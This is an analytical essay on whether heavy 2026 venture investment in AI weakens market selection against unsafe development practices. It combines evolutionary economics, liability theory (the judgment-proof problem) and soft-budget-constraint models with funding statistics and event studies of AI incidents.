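# Abundant Investment Capital and Selection Against Risky AI Practices

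## What the claim says, and how much money AI has

Market selection is the process by which firms with some practices shrink or close while firms with others survive and grow. Economists use it to explain how an industry can come to behave sensibly even when few of the people running it know in advance how to do so. In the case of safety, a company whose products hurt people should lose customers, pay damages and struggle to raise money, so careless practices should become rarer over time. One worry about artificial intelligence (AI) is that this process has stopped working because investors now put so much money into the industry that a careless company can pay for its mistakes with their money and carry on. The opposite view is that the same money pays for testing and security staff, and lets a company postpone a release that is not ready.

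### How markets select among firms

The economist Armen Alchian gave the classic account in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He objected to the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit, because under real uncertainty nobody can know which action will do that. But he argued that this hardly matters, since firms that make a positive profit survive, whatever their reasoning, and firms that make losses disappear. He illustrated this with travellers who pick their roads out of Chicago at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Eventually only the cars on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit their drivers with foresight.

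The worry about AI is that if investors readily fund every company, companies can keep operating whatever their practices, and the need to raise money no longer weeds out those that take more risks.

Alchian also remarked that the more uncertain the world is, the more often profits go to the venturesome and the lucky rather than the careful. Selection favours whatever is profitable, whether or not it is cautious.

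Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed the idea into a full theory in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Their basic unit is the routine, a firm's settled way of doing something. For an AI developer, that might be how it tests a model before release or who can veto a launch. Routines play the part that genes play in biology. Firms with profitable routines invest and expand, which gives those routines a larger share of the industry. Unprofitable firms contract and may search for other routines, sometimes by copying a rival. In Nelson and Winter's simulations of competition through innovation, a firm's current profit limits how much it can invest, and outside finance comes as a multiple of that profit. Outside finance therefore adds to the growth of firms that already profit from their customers. This link doesn't hold for an AI company that raises billions while running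 at a loss, because its growth depends on what investors expect of it.

A practice can therefore become rarer in three ways. Firms that follow it can shrink or close, firms can drop it after bad experiences of their own, and firms can copy survivors that never had it. A little arithmetic keeps these apart. Let *sᵢ* be firm *i*'s share of the industry's activity and *zᵢ* a score for how risky its practice is, so that the industry's average riskiness is *Z* = Σ *sᵢzᵢ*. Leaving new firms aside, the change in that average over a year is

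Δ*Z* = Σ Δ*sᵢ*(*zᵢ* − *Z*) + Σ *sᵢ′*Δ*zᵢ*

where *sᵢ′* is the share at the end of the year. The first sum captures shrinkage and closure, and it is negative when the riskier firms lose ground. The second captures changes inside firms, whether they learn from their own accidents or imitate somebody else.

Suppose two developers split a market evenly, a careless one with a riskiness score of 1 and a careful one with a score of 0. Average riskiness is 0.5. A scandal cuts the careless firm's share to 30%, and the average drops to 0.3 although neither firm has changed its practices. Now suppose investors instead finance price cuts that keep the careless firm's share at 50%, so the first sum is zero. If the careful firm then concludes that carelessness carries no penalty and trims its testing, raising its score to 0.4, the average rises to 0.7 through imitation alone.

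Counting bankruptcies is therefore a poor test of the claim, because firms may give up risky practices without failing, and may fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Business risk and external harm

"Risk" in this debate can mean business risk or external harm, which have little to do with each other. Business risk is the chance that a venture loses its investors' money. External harm is damage to people other than the firm and its investors that the firm does not pay for. A start-up that spends five years on AI for designing industrial catalysts has high business risk but low external harm, because it may well lose every dollar and hurt nobody. A company with steady profits and loyal customers has low business risk, but it may cause high external harm by selling a chatbot that gives some users dangerous medical advice. Here, a *risky practice* is a way of building or releasing AI that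 raises the chance of harm to users or third parties.

The distinction matters because venture investors seek out business risk. A fund buys stakes in many young companies and expects a few winners to cover the losses on the rest, and it cannot lose more on any company than it put in. Evidence that investors back more long shots in good times is therefore evidence about business risk. Applying it to external harm takes a further argument, such as that long shots are also more careless about harming the public.

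External harm becomes a business risk only when it costs the firm money, for example because customers leave, a court awards damages, or a regulator stops sales. Otherwise, selection doesn't act against the practices that caused the harm.

### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that abundant capital weakens selection against risky AI practices breaks down into four premises and a conclusion.

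1. Markets would otherwise penalise risky practice, through lost sales, legal costs, dearer finance or closure.
2. Abundant capital covers the penalty, so that a careless firm neither shrinks nor reforms.
3. Abundant capital obscures the signals, such as prices, losses and failed funding rounds, by which investors, customers and rivals might recognise a careless firm.
4. Abundant capital raises the reward for speed more than it raises the reward for caution.

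Therefore risky practices persist and spread.

If the first two premises are true, careless practices persist, because a careless firm keeps the market share it would otherwise have lost. The argument needs the fourth premise to explain why those practices would also spread. Under that premise, riskier firms gain an advantage, which gives others a reason to copy them. The third premise makes the problem worse, because firms miss the bad news that might have led them to change.

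The claim depends on Premise 1 more than it seems to. If markets do not punish unsafe practice, there is no penalty for abundant capital to offset. AI might still be dangerous, but the fault would lie with liability law or regulation, and making capital scarcer would not make markets punish unsafe practice.

Premise 2 also has a gap. Investors who cover a penalty bear its cost, and they can demand changes in return. The premise therefore holds only if investors are too optimistic, too numerous or too weak to demand changes, or if they gain from the company in other ways.

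The two camps disagree most about the fourth premise, which compares two effects of cash. Cash lets a firm buy more computing power and ship sooner, but it also lets a firm wait. A company with three years of money in the bank can survive a six-month postponement that a company with three months of money could not. Which effect is larger depends on the cost of delay, meaning the value a firm loses for each month it postpones a release. Some people in the venture business expect speed to matter more. PitchBook, which collects data on private markets, wrote in a passage that appears in GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* that the pace of AI development puts a premium on capital, and that companies with larger cash bases have "leverage to move fast and win". This is evidence of what investors believe they are buying, but it doesn't show how much of the cash goes into testing.

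### Rounds, valuations and strategic investors

Young technology companies usually raise money by selling shares to venture capital funds rather than by borrowing from banks. These funds pool money from pension funds, endowments and wealthy families. They invest in successive rounds (seed, Series A, Series B and so on), an arrangement called staged financing. Investors can stop after any round, so each new round is a test that a company may fail. The test is imperfect, because a sound company can close if nobody happens to be funding its kind of business that year, a danger called financing risk. Investors pay for some large rounds in instalments, called tranches.

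Each funding round sets a price for the company. The pre-money valuation is what the company is worth before the new cash arrives, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the cash. *Venture Monitor Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly report by PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the US industry's trade body, gives a median Series A pre-money valuation of $64 million and a median round size of $19.4 million. A company at both medians would have a post-money valuation of $83.4 million, and its new investors would own about 23% of it.

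Headline valuations can mislead because the post-money figure usually reflects the highest price anyone paid in the round, and some investors pay less. The size of a round can also mislead because it may include money committed earlier. Investors had already committed $15 billion of the $65 billion that the AI developer Anthropic raised in the second quarter of 2026.

Strategic investors, such as chip makers and cloud companies, gain from a start-up's purchases or technology as well as from its shares. A cloud company might invest a billion dollars in an AI developer that then rents a billion dollars' worth of servers from it. *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026), a survey of the US market by the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, describes cloud companies tying their investments to long cloud contracts. It also reports that the chip maker Nvidia bought over $40 billion of AI shareholdings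 in the first four months of 2026. A strategic investor may keep funding a company that a purely financial investor would drop, because the company's orders are valuable even if its shares do poorly. The investor also has its own brand and customers to protect, so a partner's scandal could hurt it.

Corporate investors took part in 21.1% of US venture deals in the first half of 2026, the lowest share in a decade, according to PitchBook and NVCA. Those deals made up 82.6% of the money invested, but that figure includes what other investors put in, so it doesn't show how much the corporations themselves contributed.

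### How abundant the money is

Capital is abundant when a firm can raise more money, more cheaply and on looser conditions, than it could in ordinary times. Quantity, price and conditions can change separately, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

AI companies received $355.9 billion of the $412.7 billion in US venture investment in the first half of 2026, or 86%. In all of 2016, they raised $12.3 billion. The table compares the first half of 2026 with two full years, including 2021, the peak of the previous boom. All figures come from PitchBook and NVCA, and amounts are in billions of dollars.

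| United States | 2021 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture investment | 358.6 | 319.2 | 412.7 |
| Part that went to AI companies | 121.2 | 209.0 | 355.9 |
| Number of deals (estimate) | 19,699 | 16,348 | 9,646 |
| Money that venture funds raised for themselves | 166.7 | 74.9 | 72.4 |
| Number of loans to venture-backed companies | 1,643 | 1,119 | 280 |

Investment slowed in the third quarter, to $98.4 billion over an estimated 5,012 deals, according to NVCA. That brought the total through September to $515.8 billion, about 44% above the full-year record set in 2021. AI's share for the nine months was 82.7%, down from 86% at mid-year, so its share in the third quarter alone must have been around 70%.

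Worldwide venture funding fell in the same way. The accounting firm KPMG counted $332.9 billion in the first quarter and $227.4 billion in the second, according to its *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), and reported $170.9 billion for the third. The first two quarters beat the previous quarterly record of $210.8 billion, set at the end of 2021, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026). The third fell short of it, though KPMG still judged that quarter to be well above historical norms. KPMG's three quarters add up to about $731 billion. Other trackers report lower totals because they define a venture deal differently: Crunchbase counted $679 billion, the figure that Huxiu uses, and CB Insights $698.3 billion, according to a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). CB Insights found that AI companies took 71% of the nine-month total but only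 55% of the third quarter's, so by the autumn AI's share was shrinking as total funding fell.

The second element is price. Capital is cheaper for founders when valuations are high, because they give up less of the company for each dollar. In the first half of 2026, the median pre-money valuation at Series A was $83 million for AI companies and $44 million for companies in other fields. At those valuations, raising $20 million would take about 19% of an AI company and about 31% of the other company. At Series D and beyond, the medians were $4.25 billion for AI companies and $644 million for the others. Valuations at every stage had passed their 2021 highs. PitchBook and NVCA attribute the 2026 rise mainly to expectations about AI, whereas low interest rates lifted nearly everything in 2021. If they are right, rising interest rates alone may not end the abundance, but disappointment with AI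 could end it quickly.

Builders of AI data centres borrow heavily. Bonds of one builder, CoreWeave, yielded 15% in October 2026, according to a report by the newsletter Newcomer summarised in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026). Newcomer estimated that the business needed a rate closer to 6%. Investors paid high prices for shares in AI companies in the same month that lenders to part of the industry were charging for serious risk.

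The third element, the conditions attached to the money, matters most to the argument, but hardly anyone measures it. J.P. Morgan's contributors to the second-quarter monitor observed that many start-ups outside the favoured group raise money on undisclosed terms, and that such secrecy often goes with clauses protecting the investors if the company does badly. These clauses are strict, but one that gives investors first claim on the proceeds of a sale, for example, does nothing for a stranger whom the product injures. KPMG expects investors to pay more attention to governance in late 2026, which might in time include safety. The monitor has no series on safety conditions. It is well established that AI money is plentiful and, for shareholders' capital, cheap, but premise 2 also depends on the assumption that this money comes without demands about safe conduct.

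### Who gets it

Most of the money went to a few companies. PitchBook and NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the five largest US deals accounted for $195.6 billion of the $267.2 billion total in the first quarter of 2026, or 73%. All other deals totaled about $72 billion, less than the US total in an average quarter of 2021.

Rounds under $100 million kept raising money at about the same annual pace, with roughly $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026. Their share of the total fell from 43.8% to 33.1% and then 12.5% over those periods because nearly all the growth went to larger rounds.

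Startups now have more trouble raising later rounds than a first one. An estimated 5,674 US companies raised a first venture round in the first half of 2026, a pace that would set an annual record. Zorz (2026), in *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*, reported figures from the investment firm DataTribe on rounds from seed to Series E. The total invested through September slightly exceeded the same months of 2021, on little more than half as many deals. The number of Series A rounds had barely changed since early 2025, while more seed companies were waiting to raise one. Founders used to need about $1 million in yearly recurring revenue before a Series A, and DataTribe now puts the figure for a strong Series A closer to $3 million. Staged financing therefore still filters small AI companies, and more strictly than a few years ago, but it selects for revenue.

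Venture funds themselves have had trouble raising money. NVCA's yearbook (2026) put their 2025 total at $67 billion, the lowest in nine years. PitchBook and NVCA have since revised it to $74.9 billion, which makes 2025 the weakest year since 2019. Fundraising recovered to $108.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but funds of $500 million or more raised 78.1% of that, and first-time funds raised about 4.5%.

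These amounts are small compared with the sums invested. Venture funds can draw on commitments from earlier years, but a gap of hundreds of billions of dollars suggests that much of the money for the largest AI companies comes from corporations, hedge funds, asset managers and sovereign wealth funds. Such investors took part in deals worth $379.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of what economists know about how venture capitalists monitor and discipline companies comes from conventional funds and ordinary start-ups, and it may not apply well to rounds of this size.

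Companies from the last boom show what happens when investors put their money elsewhere. At the end of 2025, 41% of US unicorns, private companies valued at $1 billion or more, had not raised money since at least 2022, according to the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). Shareholders can sell their stakes to other investors on the secondary market, but Dina (2026), in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*, reported that companies which last raised in 2021 traded there at a 59.1% discount. Many of them had turned down a sale or a stock-market listing during the boom because private money was easier to get, and some now cannot find a buyer or go public.

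Premise 2 therefore applies poorly to most AI start-ups, which face a real chance of failing to raise their next funding round. It applies far better to a few dozen companies, including the developers of the most capable models.

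## Whether markets punish unsafe practice at all

The best-funded AI developers could absorb a large penalty for careless conduct, but premise 1 assumes somebody would impose one. A company that harms people can lose money because customers leave, victims sue, regulators step in, employees quit or investors mark down its shares. These penalties aren't automatic, and for some kinds of harm they may hardly occur.

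### How harm could cost a company money

Customers punish carelessness if they can recognise it, mind enough to act, and have another supplier to turn to, but recognising it is the hard part. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that companies have a reason to under-invest in safety when consumers cannot find out how likely a product is to fail or how bad a failure would be. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website will soon notice if it invents refund policies, but has no easy way to tell that the same model would help a stranger plan a cyberattack. Public disclosures don't help much. According to the consultancy Oxford Economics, what companies write about AI risk in their filings tends to be generic and gives little sign of how often things go wrong or how badly.

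Sometimes the customer causes the harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments set up after a 2023 summit, gives the example of AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The harm falls on the person depicted, who may never have used the product. A developer that blocks such requests may lose a paying user, so in this case customers reward the risky practice.

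A lawsuit needs a victim who knows what caused the injury, a defendant whom a court can reach, a law that makes that defendant responsible, and enough money to pay. Legal scholars call the failure to bring an injurer to court the "disappearing defendant" problem. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes this problem from a defendant's inability to pay. An AI developer can escape suit in this way while still in business. Bengio and colleagues note that responsibility for an AI product is spread over the model's developer, the builder of the application, the business that deploys it and the user, and that it is hard to trace an injury to any one design choice. Ordinary tort, contract and criminal law do apply to AI companies, but how well they will work is still uncertain.

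Regulators can act before anyone sues, but they need rules to enforce, staff who can spot a breach, and sanctions that cost more than compliance. Such rules are difficult to establish for AI, since the best systems improve from month to month while major legislation takes years.

Employees often know about bad practices before outsiders do, and a company that depends on a few hundred scarce researchers could suffer badly if they left. The threat of resignations discourages carelessness only if the staff object to the practice, have somewhere better to go and are hard to replace. Shares in a fast-growing private company give them a reason to stay, because leaving may mean giving up a fortune. Resignations can also make a company less careful if the cautious people are the ones who leave.

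### Share prices after AI incidents

A fall in share price mostly reflects other losses that investors expect, from customers leaving or courts awarding damages. If they expect neither, the price should barely move. The fall itself hurts a listed company when it needs to sell new shares, or when its managers and staff own many of its shares. A privately held developer has no daily share price, so the nearest equivalent is what investors offer in its next funding round.

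Economists measure such falls with event studies. They estimate a share's expected return from the market's movement and subtract it from the actual return. If a share drops 5% on a day when its usual relation to the market implies a drop of 1%, its abnormal return is −4%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The companies lost value, small ones more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Failures of accuracy cost shareholders the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This order would make sense if investors mainly worry about customers, because an inaccurate service disappoints paying customers, while an unfair one may mostly hurt people it turns away.

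*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found a far larger effect, an average cumulative loss of 21.04%, but its sample was only five firms. Firms with incidents also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than firms without them. This might be because incidents weaken firms' finances, or because struggling firms have more incidents.

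Research on other kinds of corporate trouble suggests smaller penalties. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Marechal, Celeny and colleagues, covers 2012 to 2022 and finds no statistically significant effect across the market. Its method accounts for larger share price swings around such incidents and for correlation between different companies' swings. *Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) uses 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance misconduct and finds losses of up to $89.78 million, which would be about 0.09% of the value of a $100 billion company.

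AI news also makes event studies harder to do well, as Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains. When Anthropic announced features for legal work, shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell. If one company's news moves its peers' shares, those shares are a poor guide to how its own would have moved without the news.

A fall in value produces selection only if the careless firm loses more than its rivals. In the study of five financial firms, the careless firms did lose more, since the rest of the industry lost just 0.13% over three days. A disaster at a leading AI developer might hurt its rivals too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares such a disaster to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and argues that it would damage the reputation of the whole industry. (Trout works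 for a company that insures AI.) If every developer lost a tenth of its customers after one firm's mistake, market shares would stay the same and the careful firms would gain no advantage.

### Harm to strangers and harm that comes late

All of these routes are weakest for external harm, because a firm deciding whether to take a precaution counts only the harm it would bear itself. Suppose a test costs $2 million and would prevent $10 million of harm, of which the firm would bear $1 million in refunds and lost sales. The test would benefit society overall, but the firm would lose $1 million by running it, so it could decide to skip the test without being short of money, ignorant or reckless.

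Delay has a similar effect even when the firm will eventually pay in full. At a discount rate of 20% a year, roughly the return venture investors hope for, $100 million of damages ten years from now counts as about $16 million today. A $20 million precaution that would prevent all of those damages then looks like a waste. Meanwhile the practice looks profitable, so rivals have years to copy it, and the founders and early investors may have sold their shares before the first claim arrives.

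### Harm larger than the company

A company cannot lose more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed the consequences of this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A "judgment proof" person is one who cannot pay the full damages a court awards. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000.

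Let *x* be the cost of care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, *L* the damage and *y* the firm's assets. The efficient level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. When *y* is smaller than *L*, a firm that must pay for any damage it causes and cares only about its expected losses instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. It ignores damage beyond *y* because it cannot lose more than its assets.

Suppose an AI company worth $1 billion sells a product that could cause $5 billion of damage. A $30 million testing programme would cut the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. This would reduce expected damage by $50 million, which is more than the programme costs. But the owners can lose at most $1 billion, so the reduction is worth only $10 million to them, and they skip the tests. If victims also had only a one-in-five chance of getting the company into court, the tests would be worth $2 million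 to the owners. The owners would also have little reason to insure the remaining $4 billion, since their premiums would pay for losses they could otherwise leave to the victims.

The problem affects what a firm does as well as how carefully it does it. Shavell describes an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The company might not have built the plant if it would have had to pay for all the losses.

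Whether a company would run the tests also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the rule assumed so far, the company pays for the accident however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays nothing if it took proper care, so the tests would save it the whole expected penalty instead of half. Shavell assumes that the cost of the tests does not reduce what is left for victims. On that assumption, a company worth more than $1.5 billion would run them under negligence, but it would have to be worth more than $3 billion to do so under strict liability. Negligence may not have this advantage in practice. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, finds that strict liability can produce more care when care costs money, as most AI testing does.

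Shavell's result counts partly against the worry about abundant capital. Under strict liability, a firm takes more care as its assets grow, and a firm with few enough assets takes none. A funding boom that lifts the company's value from $1 billion to $4 billion would therefore make the tests worthwhile, because the owners would have four times as much to lose. But a high valuation consists largely of hopes about future profit, which may vanish after an accident and leave little for the victims. And if the company spends its new money on systems that could do $20 billion of damage, it is as judgment proof as before.

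### A model in which competition makes products safer

Tsoy (2026) sets out a more hopeful theory in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In it, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The firms face fines or lost reputation for these accidents, and the provider does not.

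The provider moves first and chooses how much safety training to give the model. The firms then bargain with it over fees, decide how much safety training to add themselves, and finally decide how much to sell. A firm's cost per sale, before the access fee, is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

where *k* is the firm's own safety training and *n* the provider's, both counted in training examples. The cost that would remain after perfect training is *a*, and *b* sets the size of the accident costs that training can remove. The exponent β governs how quickly training removes them. The exponent ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's training because it is less closely fitted to the firm's business. If the provider has not already done enough, each firm adds training until the total, *k* + *n*^ρ, reaches

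*k*ₘ = (β*bA* / λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is the price of a training example, and *A* measures how much profit the firm loses when its cost per sale rises.

Competition enters the model through *A*. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. The firm gains from those captured sales, but the industry as a whole does not. Firms therefore spend more on safety than they would if they agreed on the level that maximised their joint profit. Under Tsoy's formulas, with five firms, products halfway between unrelated and identical, and β equal to 1, the level of safety training is about 53% above that joint optimum.

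However, more competitors do not necessarily make products safer. Going from two firms to five, with the other values unchanged, lowers the safety level each firm aims for by about 17%. Each firm sells less, so it gains less from avoiding an accident cost on every sale. The provider may also invest too little, because it bears the whole cost of its training and recovers only part of the benefit through fees. In the model, shifting existing liability onto the provider would not change this, because the provider would charge more.

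The result depends most on *b*. If accidents cost the firms nothing, *b* is zero, and neither they nor the provider does any safety training, however strong the competition. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risk, treats the firms as alike, and assumes that access to the provider's model never lets one firm drive out the rest. The analysis further assumes that more safety training never makes the product less useful and that nobody gains by releasing early. Firms never close in this analysis, so it explains what surviving firms spend but not which firms survive.

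Bengio and colleagues describe a market in which several of these assumptions fail. Harm often affects third parties, or is too diffuse or delayed to trace to its source. A developer that postpones a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said that where being first brings large advantages, economic theory suggests that risk-taking may become common among the firms that survive. It also acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in AI were lacking, and that risky releases could damage trust enough to make caution profitable in the long run.

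The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Tsoy describes small, frequent accidents whose costs fall on the firm that sold the product, while the safety reports mostly cover costs that fall on others. They do conflict over speed, because a firm in Tsoy's model can take as long as it likes to test its product.

### Do safer organisations survive longer?

This theory does not show whether safe firms outlast unsafe ones. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020) tested that directly for injuries at work, using records on more than 100,000 organisations in the US state of Oregon over 25 years. Organisations with safe workplaces had lower odds of survival and shorter lives.

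Organisations with disabling injury claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, according to the Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. The researchers measured safety by these claims, in which an injured worker misses at least three days of work or is likely to be permanently disabled. They counted an organisation as surviving if it kept operating, even under new owners. Because busy, growing firms might both injure more people and survive better, the researchers controlled for growth, output per worker, staff turnover, industry and calendar time, in some cases with rough proxies. Most of the researchers had expected the opposite, on the theory that safe employers attract and keep better staff.

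The advantage was greatest for large, old organisations. Those with more than 100 employees did better with claims than without until claims passed about $9 million a quarter, a level hardly any would reach. Organisations with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing. For young, small or fast-growing ones, high claims costs were more likely to reduce survival. The researchers could not tell from the data why claims and survival went together, but they think preventing injuries costs more than it saves. Rosbach, in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds*, reports their view that companies are unlikely to hurt workers on purpose, but are right that preventing all harm would cost them more than allowing some.

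An injured employee is in a far better position than most potential victims of AI. Employees know who their employer is and usually know how they got hurt, they can claim compensation, and Oregon has a safety regulator with standards at least as strict as the national ones. If selection does not favour safety under those conditions, it seems unlikely to do so when an AI product harms strangers at a distance. The comparison is loose, though, because the leading AI developers are young and growing fast, like the organisations hurt by high claims costs, but have the finances of large companies, so it is hard to know which group they resemble.

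The study also creates a problem for the argument about capital, because Oregon's employers could prosper with poor safety records even without a funding boom. If selection in AI also favours carelessness, abundant capital might do some good, since weakening that selection would protect careful firms as much as careless ones.

### Which harms the market can punish

Markets plausibly select against failures that are frequent and visible and that quickly hurt paying customers. Examples include wrong answers, outages and leaks of a client's files, especially when the client is a business that can measure the damage and switch suppliers. Trout similarly argues from economic theory that market forces reinforce liability law for small risks and for accidents to a product's own users, but provide too little discipline for catastrophes that harm people outside the transaction. The evidence that inaccurate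 AI services cost shareholders more than unfair ones is consistent with this distinction.

A user who follows dangerous medical advice from a chatbot has some protection as a customer who can leave and can sue, but proving that the advice caused the injury may be difficult and take years. People who appear in fake intimate images have less protection because they have no business to take elsewhere and depend on the law to make the right company pay.

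Markets barely select against harm spread thinly over millions of people, such as a gradual loss of trust in what they read, because no victim loses enough to sue. They also barely select against catastrophes that cost far more than the developer is worth. Bankruptcy would remove the careless firm only after the catastrophe, and its owners would have had too little to lose to make them prevent it. Abundant capital can therefore weaken selection mainly where products fail their own customers, and markets would leave the most serious dangers of AI largely unpunished even if capital were scarce.

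## Soft budget constraints: when a failing firm expects rescue

Unsafe conduct that loses an AI company money will not drive it out of business if someone else covers the loss. Economists say a firm has a soft budget constraint when it can expect a backer to cover its losses instead of having to cut back or close. If the best-funded AI developers have soft budget constraints, premise 2 holds for them.

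### State firms that could not go bankrupt

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" in the late 1970s to explain why market reforms had done so little for his country's state-owned firms. From 1968 the government stopped setting most of them compulsory production targets and told their managers to pursue profit. But when a firm lost money, the ministry gave it a subsidy, cut its taxes, let it charge more or had the state bank extend its loans. Managers learned that lobbying the ministry paid better than cutting costs. They also kept asking for new plants and machines, because somebody else would pay if the investment failed.

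*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (2003), by Kornai, Eric Maskin and Gérard Roland, gives a definition that also applies outside socialism. A firm has a soft budget constraint when it has a deficit that it cannot cover from its own revenue and savings, and a supporting organisation, such as a ministry, a bank or a parent company, is willing to cover some or all of it. The firm's managers must also expect this support in advance and therefore behave differently from the start.

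The third part is the hardest to observe. A rescue that nobody expected could not have made the firm careless beforehand, although other firms might expect the next one because of it. For AI, one must therefore show both that investors kept funding a firm after an incident and that its managers had tested less, or released sooner, because they counted on that money.

### Why a backer would pay

Kornai, Maskin and Roland list several motives for rescue, some of which fit AI better than others. A bank that has already lent to a struggling firm may recover more by lending again than by closing it. Shareholders in a loss-making AI developer are in much the same position, and OpenAI's latest funding round provides some evidence that they invest again for this reason.

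Reputation is another motive for rescue. An official looks foolish when a project they approved fails, and so does a fund manager who writes off a famous company while asking pension funds for new money. This motive seems likely to matter in AI, but it is hard to document because a fund manager can always give a better reason for investing again.

A government may rescue a firm to save jobs and votes, or because it fears that the firm's failure would bring down lenders, suppliers and customers, which is what people mean by "too big to fail". The leading AI developers employ few people compared with the steel or car industry, so fear of wider damage is a more plausible motive for rescuing them than saving jobs.

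A state may also feel responsible for firms it owns. This motive had little bearing on American AI companies until June 2026, when, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026), President Trump spoke favourably of partial government ownership. A government with shares in a developer would have a financial reason to keep it in business, and perhaps a reason to regulate it leniently.

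The last motive on the list is corruption or favouritism. In a congressional resolution, Casar (2026) complains that the White House's AI adviser had investments in at least 449 companies with ties to AI while pushing to remove obstacles for the industry. The complaint is about deregulation and is not evidence that anyone has arranged a rescue.

### Why a lender finishes a bad project

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a rational lender may pay more to recover money it has already spent. In their model, founders know from the start whether their project is good or poor, while the lender finds out only after paying for the first stage.

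Suppose either kind of project costs 100 to start. A good one returns 130 after a year. A poor one returns nothing after a year, needs another 100, and then returns 115. The poor project loses 85 overall, so no lender would knowingly start it. After the first year, though, the first 100 is already spent. Closing the project means losing 100, while finishing it means losing 85. The lender therefore gains by refinancing if it requires a return of less than 15% on the second 100.

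The lender would be better off if it could commit in advance to never paying twice. Suppose the founder of a poor project gains 10 in salary and reputation if the project is finished, but wastes effort worth 5 if the lender closes it halfway. A founder who believed the lender would close the project would not apply for the loan. But founders can do the same calculation as the lender and see that it will pay again, so they apply, and the lender cannot tell them from the founders of good projects. Ignoring interest, lending to everybody is still profitable when at least 74% of applicants are good. Soft budget constraints can therefore arise without corruption or delusion, and Dewatripont and Maskin regard them as the normal case and think hard constraints are what need explaining.

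Now suppose the product hurts people during the first year, and lost customers, fines and damages will reduce the final payoff by *d*. If the lender requires a return of *r*, it continues as long as

115 − *d* ≥ 100(1 + *r*)

which means that *d* must be no more than 15 − 100*r*. When investors require 10%, the incident ends the project only if it cuts the payoff by more than 5. When they require 2%, it must cut the payoff by more than 13. At 15%, the project has no margin left and any cut at all would end it.

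Optimism has the same effect as cheap money. Investors who overestimate the payoff by 10% will tolerate a further cut of 11.5, compared with 8 when the required return falls from 10% to 2%. This matters for AI because PitchBook and NVCA attribute the high valuations of 2026 mainly to expectations about the technology.

Harm to outsiders doesn't factor into either decision. The project continues at either rate if an incident does 500 of damage to strangers but cuts the payoff by 3, while an incident that hurts nobody but embarrasses the company enough to cut the payoff by 14 ends the project at both rates.

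These thresholds only determine when the project closes. An incident that cuts the payoff by 4 still costs the lender 4, so the lender has a reason to insist on better testing before it pays again. It could also take a larger share of the company or replace the managers. But Dewatripont and Maskin point out that a threat to punish a founder may not be believable if the project can't be finished without them. AI investors could easily face this problem, since much of a developer's value may lie in a few people who could leave for a rival.

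### Why separate lenders can be stricter

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, splitting the money between lenders can make the threat of closure believable. The reason involves monitoring. Suppose the 115 is an average, because the finished poor project sells for either 230 or nothing. If the first lender monitors the project closely during the first year, at a cost of 5, the chance that it sells for 230 is 50%. Otherwise the chance is 40%, and the average payoff drops to 92.

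A single lender that pays for both stages will monitor, because spending 5 raises the average payoff by 23. It will then refinance the project, since 115 is more than 100.

Now suppose the first lender has no money left, and the next 100 must come from a second lender that cannot see whether the first one monitored. If it assumes the first lender did, it will ask for 200 of the 230 to break even, which leaves the first lender 30 if the project succeeds. Monitoring would then raise the first lender's chance of receiving that 30 by 10 percentage points, which is worth 3 but costs 5, so it doesn't monitor. The second lender works this out, values the project at 92 and refuses to provide 100. Founders of poor projects expect this refusal and don't seek funding in the first place.

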